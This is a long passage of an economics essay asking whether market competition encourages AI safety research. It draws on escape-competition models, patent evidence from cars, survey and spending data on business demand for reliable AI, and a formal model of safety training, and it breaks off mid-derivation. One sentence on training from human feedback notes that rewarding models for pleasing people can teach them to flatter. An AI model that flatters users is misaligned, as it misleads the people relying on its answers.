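# Does Competition Encourage AI Safety Research? Escape Competition and the Kinds of Safety Work That Pay

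## Escape competition and the question it raises about safety research

In the economics of innovation, escape competition is one reason a firm might do more research when its rivals are tougher. A successful innovation lets the firm get away from competitors who have squeezed its profits. Economists developed the idea to explain patenting and productivity growth across whole economies. It matters for artificial intelligence because the frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, compete hard with one another and also do much of the world's AI safety research. This is technical work meant to stop AI systems from causing harm through error, through misuse or by pursuing goals that nobody intended. Many people worry that competition deprives safety research of resources. If escape competition applies to this research, that worry is too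 general, and some safety work might even grow as competition increases.

The older argument is that competition discourages research. A firm pays for research up front and recovers the money only if success brings a period of above-normal profit. Competition that eliminates this profit also removes the reason to do the research. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, trace the argument to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, writing in 1943, and contrast it with a 1962 paper by Kenneth Arrow. Arrow argued that a firm in a competitive market gains more than an existing monopolist from an invention that would make its owner a monopolist. The competitive firm starts with almost no profit, so nearly all the monopoly profit would be new, while the existing monopolist would mostly replace one stream of profit with another.

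Both arguments concern the gap between two profits. A firm's post-innovation rent is the profit above a normal return that it earns after a successful innovation, and its pre-innovation rent is the profit it earns without one. The gap between them is its incentive to innovate. Suppose a firm would earn $10 million a year without an innovation and $16 million with one, a gap of $6 million, and then a strong rival arrives. If profit without the innovation drops to $4 million and profit with it to $13 million, the gap widens to $9 million. The firm earns less either way but has more reason to do research. Economists call this increase in the incentive the escape-competition effect. If profit with the innovation instead drops to $8 million, the gap shrinks to $4 million and the firm has less reason to do research. This decrease is the Schumpeterian effect, and it is strongest for firms that are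 behind, because they had little profit to lose.

### Leaders, laggards and equals

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) presents a model that contains both effects. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, two of the paper's five authors, later shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for their theory of growth through creative destruction, in which new products push out old ones (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2025).

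The model has many industries, each with two firms that make the same product. Technology advances in steps, and each step multiplies what a worker can produce by a fixed factor. A firm can never be more than one step ahead, because when it advances again, the other firm copies its previous technology. An industry is therefore either level, with two neck-and-neck firms, or uneven, with a leader and a laggard. Leaders do no research, since another step would not widen their lead.

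A leader earns a profit of π₁ and a laggard earns nothing. Two equal firms with identical goods and costs would undercut each other until neither made a profit, unless they colluded. Competition, Δ, is measured as the degree to which they fail to collude, and each earns (1 − Δ)π₁. At Δ = 0.5, they collude perfectly and split what a single leader would make. At Δ = 1, they earn nothing. An equal that innovates becomes a leader and gains Δπ₁. This is a very clean case of escape competition because competition reduces an equal's profit before it innovates but not its profit afterward.

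Each firm then picks a research intensity n, the rate at which it can expect to move up a step, at a cost of n²/2. A laggard also gets a free chance h of catching up by imitation. Firms add research until a little more of it costs as much as it adds to the value of the firm. For neck-and-neck firms, if future profits count as much as present ones, this condition reduces to n₀²/2 + hn₀ = Δπ₁, and its solution is

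n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ₁) − h.

For laggards the corresponding result is

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π₁) − (h + n₀).

As Δ rises, equals do more research and laggards do less. Δ affects laggards' research only indirectly, through n₀. A laggard that catches up becomes an equal, and tougher competition makes that position less valuable because profits are lower and the rival tries harder to pull ahead.

If h = 0.1 and π₁ = 0.5, which means the leader's workers produce twice as much as the laggard's, then raising Δ from 0.5 to 1 increases the research intensity of equals from about 0.61 to 0.90 and reduces that of laggards from about 0.46 to 0.35. The effect on total innovation depends on how many industries are level and how many are uneven, and competition changes that mix too. When competition is weak, equals are comfortable and seldom innovate, while laggards have a good reason to catch up, so industries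 spend more of their time level, where extra competition stimulates research. When competition is fierce, equals break away quickly and laggards are slow to follow, so more industries are uneven, and there extra competition discourages the only firm still doing research. Total innovation can therefore rise with competition at first and fall later, a pattern economists call the inverted U.

It need not do so. The table applies the model's formulas to two values of h; total innovation includes catching up by imitation.

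| Ease of imitation (h) | Competition (Δ) | Research by equals | Research by laggards | Share of industries uneven | Total innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 69% | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 80% | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 58% | 0.785 |
| 0.3 | 0.725 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 67% | 0.804 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 73% | 0.790 |

With h = 0.3, total innovation follows a shallow inverted U as competition increases, peaking near Δ = 0.725. With h = 0.1, it only falls, even though equals do about 50% more research. Aghion and colleagues prove that for other values it only rises. The inverted U is thus one possible outcome, but in every case more competition leads equals to do more research and laggards to do less.

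### What the data show

Aghion and colleagues drew their evidence from 311 firms on the London Stock Exchange, in seventeen industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by the firms' US patents, weighting each by how often later patents cited it. They measured competition as one minus the industry's average profit as a share of sales, after deducting the cost of capital. A value of 1 means that price equals cost, and 0.9 means a margin of 10%. This gave them 354 observations, each covering one industry in one year.

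Patenting rose with competition until the competition measure reached about 0.95, which corresponds to a 5% margin, and then declined. The peak was close to the median industry, so many observations fell on both sides of it. The paper's preferred estimates control for lasting differences between industries and for shocks that affected all industries in a given year. The curve fitted from those estimates predicts patenting at roughly 30% of the peak in an industry with a 13% margin and roughly 70% in one with a 1% margin.

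Profit margins are an imperfect measure of competition, because a successful innovator earns more and so makes its industry look less competitive. To get round this, the study used policy changes that affected industries at different times for reasons with little obvious connection to innovation: the Thatcher government's privatizations, the European Single Market and rulings by the British merger authority. This barely changed the curve. As the model also predicted, technology gaps between firms were wider in more competitive industries, and the curve was steeper where firms were closer in technology. Using research spending in place of patents gave a curve of the same shape, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

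Twenty years later, the statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed the data in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025). The original study had fitted a quadratic curve, which has to turn somewhere. Gelman instead fitted two straight lines joined by a smooth bend, which could keep rising, flatten or fall. He still found a decline, with a probability above 99%, but this result depends on the assumption, shared by both analyses, that the curve has the same shape in every industry. In a longer account, *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), he was also puzzled that the furniture industry had so many patents, and he doubted that patent counts are a good enough measure to support the claim about innovation.

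Other studies have found different relationships between competition and innovation. *Investment and competition over the business lifecycle* (2025), a review by Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, describes economist Juan Correa's attempt to reproduce the inverted U from the same data. Correa found that competition and innovation rose together in the first decade and had no relationship afterward. He linked the break to the creation in 1982 of a new US appeals court that changed how likely patents were to win approval. Hashmi (2013), in a paper also titled *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers. Hashmi suggested that British industries might be more neck-and-neck than American ones, or that the result might reflect differences between the data sets. A study of Spanish data, reviewed by Griffith and Van Reenen, found a positive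 relationship. Its version of the 2005 model allows laggards to go bankrupt, which gives those in danger of closing a reason to innovate that the original leaves out.

Studies of Chinese import competition are similarly split. One found that more exposed firms in twelve European countries took out more patents, while another found that more exposed American firms took out fewer. Researchers on both sides have suggested that the inverted U could reconcile the results, if European markets were less competitive to begin with and so lay to the left of the peak. That may be right, but the inverted U can fit either result after the fact, and it is of little use for prediction unless one knows beforehand which side of the peak an industry is on.

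Studies of single industries avoid some of these problems, but their results are hard to generalize. The industries studied are also more like frontier AI, where a few firms with large research budgets compete. In a model of the rivalry between the chipmakers Intel and AMD, Intel would have innovated about 4% more without AMD, but consumers would have been worse off because of higher prices. In hard disk drives, innovation rose as the number of firms went from one to three, then roughly leveled off. After the US government broke up the telephone monopoly Bell System, Bell's own patenting fell, but according to the CMA, its competitors more than made up the difference.

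Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U has "held up reasonably well", and that on average the effect of competition on innovation is more often positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper, so this assessment of the curve is not neutral. The positive average effect has broader support than the downward half of the curve. The CMA also finds that most of the evidence points to a positive effect in markets where firms have some power over prices, though with large differences between industries.

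### Innovation that pays and innovation that does not

People have begun to apply the inverted U to AI. AI World's short commentary *The real cost of AI* (2026) uses it to explain why the price of frontier-grade AI collapsed in 2025. It argues that the United States and China are closely matched, and that closely matched rivals keep spending to stay level. This conflates how close the rivals are with how hard they compete, which the 2005 model treats separately. Still, cheaper and better AI is the sort of innovation the model describes, because a developer that has it can expect to win customers.

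The argument depends on success raising profit, which happens automatically in the model because an innovation lowers the innovator's costs. Suppose instead that a developer makes its AI system safer in a way that no buyer notices and that leaves its costs and sales unchanged. Success then adds nothing to the firm's profit, so even a firm with thin profits can't use this innovation to escape competition. In the equation for neck-and-neck firms, the right-hand side, Δπ₁, becomes zero, and so does n₀, whatever happens to Δ. If the safer system is also slower, turns away paying customers, or reaches the market later, success lowers profit and the firm has a reason to avoid it.

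The patent studies cannot settle what happens in such cases. They pool all patents, so a patent on an airbag counts the same as one on a faster engine if later patents cite them equally often. Firms also mostly patent what they hope to make money from, so an invention that protects strangers and earns its inventor nothing is unlikely to appear in these data.

Competition can also shrink the post-innovation rent, because rivals who quickly copy a safety feature compete away the reward for having it first. *Competition and the value of innovation* (2025) measures how sensitive that kind of reward is to competition. It studied firms whose direct competitors had just announced a merger, which tends to soften competition. Patents granted to those firms immediately after the announcement were worth 2.8% more on average, and the effect was larger for mergers more likely to harm competition. The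 incentive to do safety work therefore depends on both whether success is profitable and whether competition reduces that profit less than it reduces the profit of a firm that did nothing.

Customer-valued safety is safety work that buyers will pay for, because it protects them or because they care about the harm it prevents. A bank that uses an AI system to answer questions about accounts loses money and goodwill when the system invents an answer, so it has good reason to pay more for a system that does so less often. Third-party safety is safety work that almost wholly benefits people outside the sale. For example, a safeguard that stops a model from helping someone make a biological weapon mainly protects potential victims, most of whom have no dealings with the developer. Economists call a cost or benefit to people who are neither buyer nor seller an externality. Ordinary research already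 creates one because other firms learn from it, and the CMA notes wide agreement that private firms therefore do too little research. The shortfall is larger for third-party safety, because most of the harm it prevents would also have fallen on people other than the developer and its customers.

Much safety work protects both customers and outsiders. Defenses that stop an AI agent from obeying malicious instructions hidden in an email protect the customer who runs the agent and the people whose messages it can read. Developers can also have a financial reason to protect outsiders. Courts may hold them liable for damage to outsiders, or buyers may care about strangers, as in a 2023 model of clean innovation in which some consumers will pay to pollute less. In models of a race to superhuman AI, by contrast, safety work slows a developer down.

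The question for each kind of AI safety work is therefore who would pay a developer for doing it well, and whether stronger competition makes that payment matter more or less to the developer's profits.

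## Cleaner cars: innovation for buyers who care about harm to others

A car's exhaust harms people who neither bought nor sold the car, so research into cleaner cars looks like third-party safety. A firm that wants only profit may still have a reason to do this research, because some drivers will pay more for a cleaner car, even though their own exhaust makes no noticeable difference to the air they breathe. In *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023) asked whether buyers like these can turn pollution control into a way to escape competition. They built a model, based largely on the 2005 one, and tested it on patents from the car industry.

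### How buyers' concern becomes profit

In the model, two carmakers start out able to build the same car at the same cost, c. A successful innovation divides the car's emissions by γ, so γ = 2 halves them. Buyers value the cleaner car γ^δ times as much as the old one, where δ measures how much they care about their own emissions. With γ = 2, they would pay twice as much for it if δ = 1, about 7% more if δ = 0.1, and nothing extra if δ = 0. They would pay more out of guilt or embarrassment, since they get no personal benefit from the cleaner exhaust.

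Suppose that one firm succeeds. Its rival still sells the old car and can cut the price no lower than c. The innovator can charge γ^δ × c, the most that buyers will pay rather than switch to the rival, and take the whole market. Each car still costs c to build, so the innovator keeps a fraction 1 − γ^(−δ) of its revenue. Buyers spend a fixed total on cars, which the model sets at 1, and the innovator's profit is therefore

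π = 1 − γ^(−δ).

If the attempt fails, the two firms sell identical cars. Even if they collude perfectly, they can't charge more than γ^δ × c, because smaller companies can sell the previous generation of cars, which pollute γ times as much. Each firm earns (1 − Δ)π, as in the 2005 model.

Success therefore raises profit by π − (1 − Δ)π = Δπ. One of the two firms, chosen at random, has an idea worth pursuing. It picks a research intensity z, which is its probability of success, at a cost of κz²/2. A little more z costs κz and brings in Δπ, so the firm stops where the two are equal:

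z = (Δ/κ)(1 − γ^(−δ)).

With γ = 2 and κ = 1, raising Δ from 0.5 to 1 doubles z, from 0.25 to 0.5 when δ = 1 and from about 0.03 to 0.07 when δ = 0.1. When δ = 0, z stays at zero. Competition multiplies the incentive created by buyers' concern, which is why Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues call the two complements.

If buyers don't care about harm to others, competition neither encourages nor discourages this research. The same is true of any safety improvement that leaves a firm's costs and sales unchanged.

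The model generously assumes that the cleaner car costs no more to build. Suppose instead that it costs 5% more, with γ = 2 and δ = 0.1. The innovator can charge about 7% more than its rival's cost, for a profit of about 0.02. Two equal firms that collude would earn about 0.033 each, so neither has a reason to innovate. If they compete fully, they earn nothing without innovating, so a profit of 0.02 is worth pursuing. Competition can therefore determine whether firms do any research on a costly improvement, as long as buyers will pay more than the added cost for it. If the cleaner car costs 8% more to build, buyers won't pay enough to cover the added cost, so firms have no reason to develop it however strongly they compete.

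### Why total harm can still rise

Competition also makes cars cheaper, and people buy more of them. This volume effect works against the cleaner technology. Total emissions in the model are

X = (1 − z) × y + z × y₁/γ,

where y is the number of cars sold in a market where nobody has pulled ahead, and y₁ is the number sold by a successful innovator. Because buyers spend a fixed sum, halving the price doubles the number of cars. The table works this out for γ = 2 and c = 1. An emissions figure of 1 is what the old cars would emit if firms sold them at cost.

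| Buyer concern (δ) | Cost of research (κ) | Research at Δ = 0.5 | Research at Δ = 1 | Emissions at Δ = 0.5 | Emissions at Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

In the top row, competition doubles research, but emissions still rise by 43%. Half the markets end up without a cleaner car, and in those markets the price has halved. In the bottom row, research is five times cheaper, firms do much more of it in response to competition, and emissions fall by about 4%. Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues prove more generally that as competition increases, emissions always fall if research is cheap enough and always rise if it is expensive. At costs in between, they rise and then fall. Stronger buyer concern reduces emissions at any level of competition, and reduces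 them more when competition is strong.

So showing that competition encourages clean research would not show that competition is good for the people breathing the exhaust. The model also leaves out research that makes products more harmful. According to the paper, if firms could also develop dirtier products, such as bigger SUVs, competition would generally stimulate both kinds of research. Buyers' values would still raise the share of research that is clean.

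### What happened to car patents

The test covers 7,060 firms in the car industry that patented something in 1998–2002 or in 2008–2012. Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues classed inventions as clean if they involved electric or hydrogen propulsion or related technology such as batteries, and as dirty if they involved the internal-combustion engine. They counted each invention once, however many countries the firm patented it in. The average patenting firm had 0.78 clean inventions and 4.3 dirty ones in the earlier period, and 3.2 of each in the later period.

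The study estimated how much each firm's customers cared about the environment using two international surveys, which had asked people in 25 countries whether they would accept higher taxes, higher prices or a lower income to protect it. The study averaged the answers for each country and weighted the countries by where the firm had filed patents in earlier decades, on the grounds that firms protect inventions where they expect to sell. For a firm with most of its old patents in Germany, German answers therefore count the most.

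Like the 2005 study, this one took narrow margins as a sign of strong competition. To keep a firm's own patents from distorting the measure, it estimated competition in each country from firms outside that firm's narrow line of business, then applied the same country weights. It compared changes between the two periods to remove lasting differences between firms, and controlled for fuel prices, environmental policy, national income, population, sector, home country and main market.

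At the average level of competition, a rise of one standard deviation in exposure to pro-environmental values was associated with growth in clean patents 16% higher than growth in dirty ones. Where competition was one standard deviation above average, the figure was 20%. Competition by itself had no statistically significant effect. This is roughly what the model predicts if buyers' concern is positive but weak, because competition multiplies the effect of that concern. An earlier working paper by the same economists, covering 8,562 firms in 42 countries, reached the same broad conclusion.

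The evidence for an extra effect of competition is weaker than the evidence for an effect of values. Values were associated with more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. The combination of values and competition was associated with significantly fewer dirty patents, but the increase in clean patents was about half as large and could easily be due to chance. On these figures, competition among firms with concerned customers mainly steered research away from petrol and diesel engines. When each firm's patenting in each country was treated as a separate observation, the combination was instead associated with significantly more clean patents and had no clear effect on dirty ones. An alternative calculation of the margins of error also makes the increase in clean patents significant in the main analysis, though according to the study, its setting lies partly outside the conditions under which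 that method has been proved valid.

Either result is consistent with a shift toward cleaner research, but the two would have different implications for safety, because a firm that stops developing a dangerous product has not necessarily developed a safer one.

Survey answers are also a weak guide to spending, since people can say they would pay more and then not do it. Chiu, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Green Products*, instead studied products on sale, by searching American trademarks registered between 1981 and 2020 for environmentally friendly goods and services. Firms must sell a product or service before they can complete a registration. Companies with more of these trademarks had higher market values and faster sales growth afterward. The higher values were concentrated in industries that sell to consumers and were larger when public attention to the environment was high. Share prices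 did not jump when a registration came through, so the gain seems to have come from customers rather than from investors who like green companies. The gain appeared only when the green products belonged to a firm's core business, and only for firms that already had experience with such products, which suggests that a token green line earns little.

### Buyers' values against a price on harm

Between the two periods, the clean share of clean and dirty car patents rose by about 35 percentage points. Buyers' values can't explain the rise, because people in most of the countries became less willing to pay for the environment. Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues estimate that changes in fuel prices, values and competition together account for 20.2 points. Values and competition alone lowered the share by about 1.1 points, so fuel prices contributed roughly 21. Changes in environmental policy account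 for nearly all of the remaining 14 points, although the estimate of the policy effect is imprecise.

The same study also estimated what would happen if values recovered by as much as they had fallen and competition increased by as much as it had in the past decade. The clean share would rise by 5.4 points, the same as from a 17% rise in fuel prices worldwide. That is a substantial effect for a change in attitudes, and the study presents it as an alternative where higher fuel taxes are politically impossible. But values account for 5.2 of the 5.4 points, partly because the assumed increase in competition is small and some firms already face strong competition.

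Fuel prices let carmakers sell cleaner cars even to buyers who do not care about pollution (δ = 0), because an electric car saves them money on fuel. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) measured how patenting responded to fuel prices among 3,412 firms between 1986 and 2005. A 10% higher fuel price, including tax, was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Government research subsidies and limits on exhaust emissions had no statistically significant effect on clean patents.

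Patents on more efficient petrol and diesel engines, which the 2016 study called grey, responded only weakly to fuel prices. A higher price makes saving fuel more valuable but also shrinks the market for engines that burn it. The study also found that firms with a stock of dirty patents went on to produce many more of them, so a later price increase has to counteract more expertise in dirty technology.

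Neither study of car patents shows whether competition strengthens the response to a price or a rule. Dai, Duan and Ng (2025) examined this in *Innovating Green* using the US Clean Air Act, which imposes stricter controls on factories in counties where the air breaches federal limits. They followed 1,903 firms between 2000 and 2021 and compared those with a plant in a county that had newly breached the limits with similar firms elsewhere. Among firms facing stricter controls, a one-standard-deviation increase in competition was associated with 5.6% to 7.2% more green patents. Competition had no such effect among firms whose rules had not changed, and no effect on other kinds of patents.

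Escape competition is a natural explanation. A rule that penalizes dirty plants cuts the pre-innovation rent, and cuts it more where rivals are ready to take customers from a firm that can't expand. Dai and colleagues found that competitive firms that innovated later gained market share, sales and corporate customers, though their overall market value did not rise significantly. The gains may have only offset the cost of the rules, which would explain why the firms had not cleaned up voluntarily. Liability or fines could affect AI developers the way the Clean Air Act affected these firms.

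### From cars to AI

The car model's volume effect carries over most directly to AI. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand for AI models is just above one, so a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10%. The car model assumes nearly the same response, because it holds total spending fixed. In the 2026 journal version, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, concludes that demand is less responsive to price overall. It also finds some sign that people use very cheap models for so many more tasks that total use goes up.

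If each use of an AI system carries a fixed risk to outsiders, safety has to improve about as fast as use grows to keep total harm from rising. This reasoning fits frequent, minor harms, such as false statements about real people, better than it fits rare disasters. The risk that someone uses a model to make a weapon, for example, depends on a few dangerous users, so cheaper access for everyone else may not change it much.

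The car model also assumes that both firms can use the best existing technology for free at the start of every period, so neither is behind when research begins. This may make competition look better than it would in AI, because it leaves out laggards, whom tougher competition discourages in the 2005 model. Frontier AI is perhaps closer to this assumption than most industries, since Demirer and colleagues find frequent turnover among the leading models. But a developer whose model is clearly less capable would probably have to catch up before a safety advantage won it many customers. Free copying also limits the car innovator's advantage to a single period, and rivals might copy an AI safeguard even sooner.

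Buyer concern may also be weaker for AI than for cars. Drivers cause their own cars' exhaust, and δ measures their discomfort about that. An accounting firm that uses a chatbot to draft letters does not make the chatbot more dangerous in someone else's hands. The firm might still prefer a responsible supplier, but it would have to care about what the supplier's other customers do, which is a more demanding kind of concern.

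Buyers must also be able to see what they are paying for. Most of the patents that counted as clean concern electric and hydrogen vehicles, and anyone can tell an electric car from a petrol one. *Do market forces erode moral actions?* (Baland and Ferroni, 2026) models markets where customers know only how well an industry behaves on average. A firm that improves its conduct then pays the full cost but shares the credit with every rival. In the simplest case, if firms care only about profit, each of five firms makes a fifth of the effort a monopolist would. Collusion does not solve the problem, because customers still can't tell the firms apart. The problem does shrink if the firms own shares in one another.

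Putting the same assumption into the car model reverses the effect of competition, which now discourages clean research even though buyers care about cleanliness. If buyers know only the average cleanliness of the two carmakers, the innovator can't charge more than its rival. Under all-out competition both still sell at cost, and the research earns nothing. If they collude, the improved average lets both charge more relative to the older cars that smaller companies sell, so the innovator recovers some of its research spending.

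Baland and Ferroni were responding to Dewatripont and Tirole's *The Morality of Markets* (2023), which argues that competition usually makes no difference to how ethically firms behave. Suppose a cleaner method adds $5 to the cost of each unit and buyers will pay $8 more for the result. The firm gains $3 a unit by switching, however many rivals it has. If buyers will pay only $2 more, the firm loses $3 a unit by switching, again regardless of rivals, and will do so only if its owners care enough to bear the loss. This result holds only if firms can adjust their prices freely. If prices are fixed, by a regulator for example, tougher competition improves conduct when buyers value good conduct and worsens it when they prefer the opposite.

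The irrelevance result and the car model differ on the effect of competition mainly because they concern different kinds of spending. Dewatripont and Tirole assume that the cost of ethical conduct grows in proportion to output. A firm pays for research before it sells anything, and has to recover the money from the increase in total profit that success brings. Competition changes the size of that increase. For an AI developer, extra computation to check every answer is like the $5 in the example, and inventing a new safeguard is like the research on cleaner cars.

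Both arguments depend on buyers being able to tell one product from another. Baland and Ferroni suggest labels, like those for organic food or fair trade, as one remedy when buyers can't. A company that uses a chatbot soon learns how often the chatbot invents answers, but it has no comparable way to learn how the same model would respond to a stranger who wanted to build a weapon, unless someone the company trusts tests the model and publishes the result.

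## Reliability in AI sold to businesses

A company that uses a chatbot to answer customers bears much of the harm when the chatbot states something false, gives advice it is not qualified to give, or handles the same request well one day and badly the next. The company can also check whether reliability has improved by using the product. Reliability research is therefore the clearest candidate for safety work that pays.

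Suppose a bank can buy AI from either of two equally good developers, and errors would cost it $1 million a year with either one. One developer then finds a way to prevent $400,000 of those losses. The bank will now pay that developer up to $400,000 a year more than it would pay the other. If competition had already pushed both developers' prices down to cost, the whole $400,000 is new profit. If they had colluded, and each had made an average of $200,000 a year from such a client, the discovery would add only $200,000. Tougher competition therefore gives developers more reason to do the research, as it does with cleaner cars, but here buyers don't need to care about strangers because they are protecting themselves.

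An early case is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained in 2022. People ranked the model's answers, and the training rewarded answers like the ones they preferred. Researchers had developed this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, largely to make AI systems do what people intend, but it also made a better product. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 when it was supposed to rely on a text it had been given. The method became standard in commercial chatbots, though rewarding a model for pleasing people can teach it to flatter them.

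### What buyers say and what they do

Business buyers say in surveys that they care more about accuracy than price. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) surveyed 3,003 American managers in July. At companies with at least 5,000 employees, 78% said that accurate, high-quality output was very important in deciding whether to keep or change an AI platform, the highest share for any of the twelve factors. Security and privacy came second at 75%, and total cost came eighth at 52%. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* describes a survey of 820 decision makers in which 55% named reliability and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as their organization's main difficulty in adopting generative AI.

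Managers can call accuracy very important without letting it affect their decisions. Morning Consult also asked about the reasons for actual decisions, which are more informative. Among the largest companies that had changed their AI setup in the past year, 49% gave better model quality or performance as a major reason, 48% gave security, privacy or data governance, and 22% gave lower cost. These are still the managers' own accounts, and "quality" can mean that a model is more capable as well as more reliable. A survey of chief information officers by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, provides slightly more direct evidence about reliability. In it, 54% said that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had sped up adoption, and one reason they gave was that greater accuracy made the models easier to trust.

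Developers believe this demand exists, or at least they market to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses. In a leaflet for business customers, Anthropic promises that its safety measures mean "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines", all of which benefit the buyer.

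Spending is better evidence than surveys or sales material. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, where users can easily switch between models. Between May and September 2025, closed models, which customers can use only on their developers' terms, handled about 80% of the traffic, even though they cost several times as much as open models that reached about 90% of their performance. *State of AI* attributes part of this pattern to reliability, arguing that companies pay high prices for critical tasks and that developers hesitate to build on some nearly free models because they are not quite dependable. This explanation is an inference, since the traffic data show which models people chose but not why.

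Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reported more recent figures from Ramp, whose customers use it to pay their suppliers. The top models from OpenAI and Anthropic took 69.5% of AI spending in October 2026, up from 67.7% a month earlier, even though the average price of using AI fell by 21% that month. Revenue also seems to depend on quality. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), put the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. That growth was slow for Anthropic, and Mowshowitz attributed it mainly to a period when its models compared less well with rivals' in practical quality, along with worries about how long one model's service retained customers' data.

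Cost matters more in practice than the surveys suggest. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the cheaper DeepSeek. The head of another company, Mill, told Axios (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026) that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential". Customer service and support rose from 0.8% of the AI spending that Ramp could classify by department in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects these departments to favor cheaper and faster models. If so, some of the chatbots that talk to the public most will run on cheaper models, even though their false statements directly harm people outside the company.

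A developer also gains little from greater reliability if customers never switch providers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of corporate teams changed their model provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Yet over two years Anthropic's share of corporate spending on language models rose from 12% to 40% and OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) concludes from Ramp's data that companies switch easily between developers based on performance, price and limits on where their data may go.

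These findings are compatible because companies mostly add suppliers instead of replacing them. In October 2026, 44.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI at all, so at least half of those paying for AI paid both. A company with two suppliers can give more of its work to whichever makes fewer mistakes, without canceling the other.

### Reliability apart from ability

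These spending figures don't separate a model's reliability from its ability, and the two can differ. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) used 23,392 trials to measure how dependably AI models complete tasks of different lengths. On the longer tasks, GLM-4.5 Air succeeded 77% of the time in one field and 91% in another, but only 50% in a third. A buyer who tested it only in the first two fields would have overestimated how often it succeeds in the third.

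The same data show why a buyer might pay for fewer failures. Averaged over the three fields, DeepSeek V3 completed about 83% of the longer tasks on the first attempt and Llama 3.3 70B about 45%. Developers price their models by the token, which is a fragment of a word, and a million tokens of output cost $0.28 from DeepSeek V3 and $0.10 from Llama 3.3 70B. If a task takes a million tokens of output, and we ignore the cost of the input, DeepSeek V3 costs 18 cents more per task and fails about 39 percentage points less often. It is therefore the better purchase whenever a failure costs the buyer more than about 47 cents. Both models are well behind the best models of late 2026, but the same reasoning applies to an expensive model whose failures cost a company thousands of dollars.

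The example also shows how much of this value a seller can lose. Anyone can download DeepSeek V3 and sell access to it, so competition among hosts keeps the price low. Buyers whose failures are costly get most of the benefit from the model's dependability.

### A model of safety training and its buyers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out how much safety training businesses would do for themselves, how much their AI provider would do for them, and how competition changes both amounts. One provider supplies an AI model to m client firms that compete with one another. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbot might give unqualified legal advice to someone asking about a cancellation. Such an accident costs the agency money through a damaged reputation or a fine. The provider suffers no direct loss, so it cares about accidents only because it can charge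 higher fees for a safer model.

First, the provider decides how much safety training to do. Each client then bargains with the provider over a fee, decides whether to do further safety training of its own, and finally chooses how much to sell. The more the clients sell in total, the lower their prices.

A client's cost per unit of sales, before it pays the provider, is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is what the unit would cost if safety training were perfect, and b is the size of the accident costs that more training could reduce. The client trains on k examples of its own. The provider's n examples help every client but are less relevant to any one of them, so they count as only n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The value of n starts at 1 to account for any safety the model has before extra training. A higher β means that accident costs fall faster with more training data, in line with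 the scaling laws for how AI models improve as data increases.

Each example costs the client λ. What it saves depends on A, the amount by which the client's profit falls for each small unit of extra cost per sale. The client chooses k to make −Ab/(k + n^ρ)^β − λk as large as possible, which means adding examples until the last one saves only as much as it costs. The solution is

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

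So the client aims for a total of k_m and makes up whatever the provider hasn't supplied. It trains more when accidents are costly (high b), when data are cheap (low λ), and when its profit is sensitive to its costs (high A).

Competition enters through A. If M is the size of the market, w is the provider's cost of running the model for each unit the client sells, and γ is how similar the clients' products are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then

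A = 2(2 + γ(m − 2))Mq* / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1))], and q* = (1 − a − w)/(2 + γ(m − 1)).

Here q* is roughly the quantity each client sells per unit of market size. The formulas are approximations that hold when accident costs and the savings from using AI are both small compared with the clients' margins.

### Why clients overshoot and still do less

If all the firms coordinated to maximize their combined profit, they would use the same formula for k_m but with a smaller number in place of A:

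A_ind = 2Mq*/(2 + γ(m − 1)).

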